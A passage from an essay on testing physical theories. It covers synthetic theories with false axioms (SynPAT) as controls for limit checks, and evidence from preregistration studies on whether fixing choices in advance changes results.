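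A rate of three in eight depends on the choice of controls, and a theorist who wants a low rate can choose absurd ones. One remedy is to have a program generate the controls. *SynPAT* (Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that writes synthetic physical theories, each consisting of a few polynomial equations, or axioms, in which the units match. The program derives a law from the axioms by algebra and produces data that obey the law, with or without random noise. It also makes false versions of a theory by replacing one axiom with another that has the right units and does not contradict the rest. The published collection has 216 theories and five false versions of each.

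One example starts from three true axioms about two bodies in orbit. Their masses are m₁ and m₂, their distances from the common centre of mass are d₁ and d₂, F is the force between them, and w measures how fast they revolve:

- d₁m₁ = d₂m₂
- F(d₁ + d₂)² = Gm₁m₂
- F = m₂d₂w²

With D for the total distance d₁ + d₂, these give Kepler's third law in the form w² = G(m₁ + m₂)/D³. One of the program's replacements for the last axiom is Fm₁ = d₁m₁²w² + d₁m₂²w². Working through the algebra with this false axiom gives

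w² = [G(m₁ + m₂)/D³] × m₁²/(m₁² + m₂²).

The extra factor tends to 1 as m₂/m₁ goes to zero. For the Sun and Jupiter, it differs from 1 by less than one part in a million, so the false theory easily passes a limit check on the planets. The theory fails for two stars of equal mass, where the factor is ½ and the predicted period is 41% too long. Double stars would therefore be a good held-out case.

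Another replacement, F + 2d₁m₁w² = d₂m₂w², gives Kepler's law with a minus sign, so no orbit is possible. If the dictionary may match G with minus Newton's constant, the sign disappears and this theory passes too, which is a reason to allow only positive factors. The rule from Carnot's case, that an entry must work for every experiment, would also exclude this match, because lead balls in a laboratory attract each other.

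To use such theories as controls, someone would have to hide the names of the variables, mix true and false versions, and ask people to match them to known laws without saying which versions were true. The share of false theories that pass would show how much evidence a pass provides. Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues did not run this test, and their program has no step for taking limits. They did test AI Hilbert, a program that looks for a law using axioms and data. On data without noise, it found the right law for 23 of 36 theories when it had the true axioms, and for 12 of 36 when one axiom was false. (Their text mentions 44 sampled theories, but their results cover 36.) In those 12 cases the data evidently made up for the false axiom, so finding the right law did not show that the axioms were right.

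Even when there is no error, a law does not uniquely determine its axioms. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) lists six pairs of axioms that all yield the equation b²x² = az². One pair is x² = ay² and by = z. Another has by = −z instead, and a third sets both a and b to zero. Distinguishing the first two would require measuring y or testing other laws that contain it.

### Evidence borrowed from other fields

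The argument for fixing a dictionary early relies so far on arithmetic and examples. The numerical evidence that committing to choices in advance changes results comes from medicine, psychology and economics, where researchers register their hypotheses and methods before they see the data.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had registered in advance and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 of the later trials had registered, which meant naming the main outcome beforehand, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health, so nearly half might have reported success if the investigators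 had been free to choose their outcome afterwards. A theorist who can choose which expression to call "heat" after seeing the calorimeter reading has the same freedom.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. There were few trials. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the period, which made further benefits harder to show, and the institute became more involved in running the trials.

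The contrast in psychology is just as large. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared ordinary papers with registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. But the format also stops journals from rejecting negative results, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from fixing the plan early.

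Registration without that guarantee has a weaker record. Pick, Takola and colleagues call the evidence mixed in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. In the one comparison they cite that excluded registered reports, 69% of results were positive with registration and 68% without. They suggest that vague plans and undisclosed departures from them may be the reason. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from economics in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* They found that registration alone made no detectable difference, but registration with a detailed analysis plan was associated with fewer signs of manipulated results.

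A dated dictionary entry reading "q is the current" would probably do little good unless it also gave the factor, unit, instrument and range. But a doctor starting a trial doesn't know which patients will die in the next year, while a limit check is a calculation, and the theorist already knows the law it should reproduce, such as Ohm's law. Secret factors and a second dictionary may therefore matter more here than registration.

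### Three objections

A frozen dictionary can still be changed, but each change gets a new version number and a new test. Changes may be needed because early freezing can lock in a mistake, as it did with Einstein's assumption of flat space. Klein and Roodman likewise see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong just because the analysis was blind. They ask only that the paper say which steps came after the unblinding. A failed check counts against the theory and dictionary together, as in Campbell's example. The theorist can leave an entry blank if the law doesn't need it, as Einstein could have done with the spatial coefficients.

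The procedure can test a dictionary people already have, but it cannot supply a missing concept. Carnot could not have matched caloric to entropy in 1824, because nobody yet had the concept of entropy. When someone introduces a new concept, the theory gets a new version of its dictionary, and the laws that suggested the concept no longer count as tests. An expression with no known counterpart gets the entry "none so far", so the next reader knows where to look.

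The proposer of a theory should have the first say on what its symbols mean, provided they put it in writing before the check. They may object that an outsider's dictionary tests a different theory, much as Verlinde's defenders said of Kobakhidze's neutron calculation. But if the proposer leaves an entry blank, others will fill it in, and their results then apply to the theory with that entry. The second dictionary isn't meant to overrule the proposer's. If both pass, the result doesn't depend on one person's choice. If only the proposer's passes, the proposer should be able to justify the differing entry without mentioning the law it recovers.
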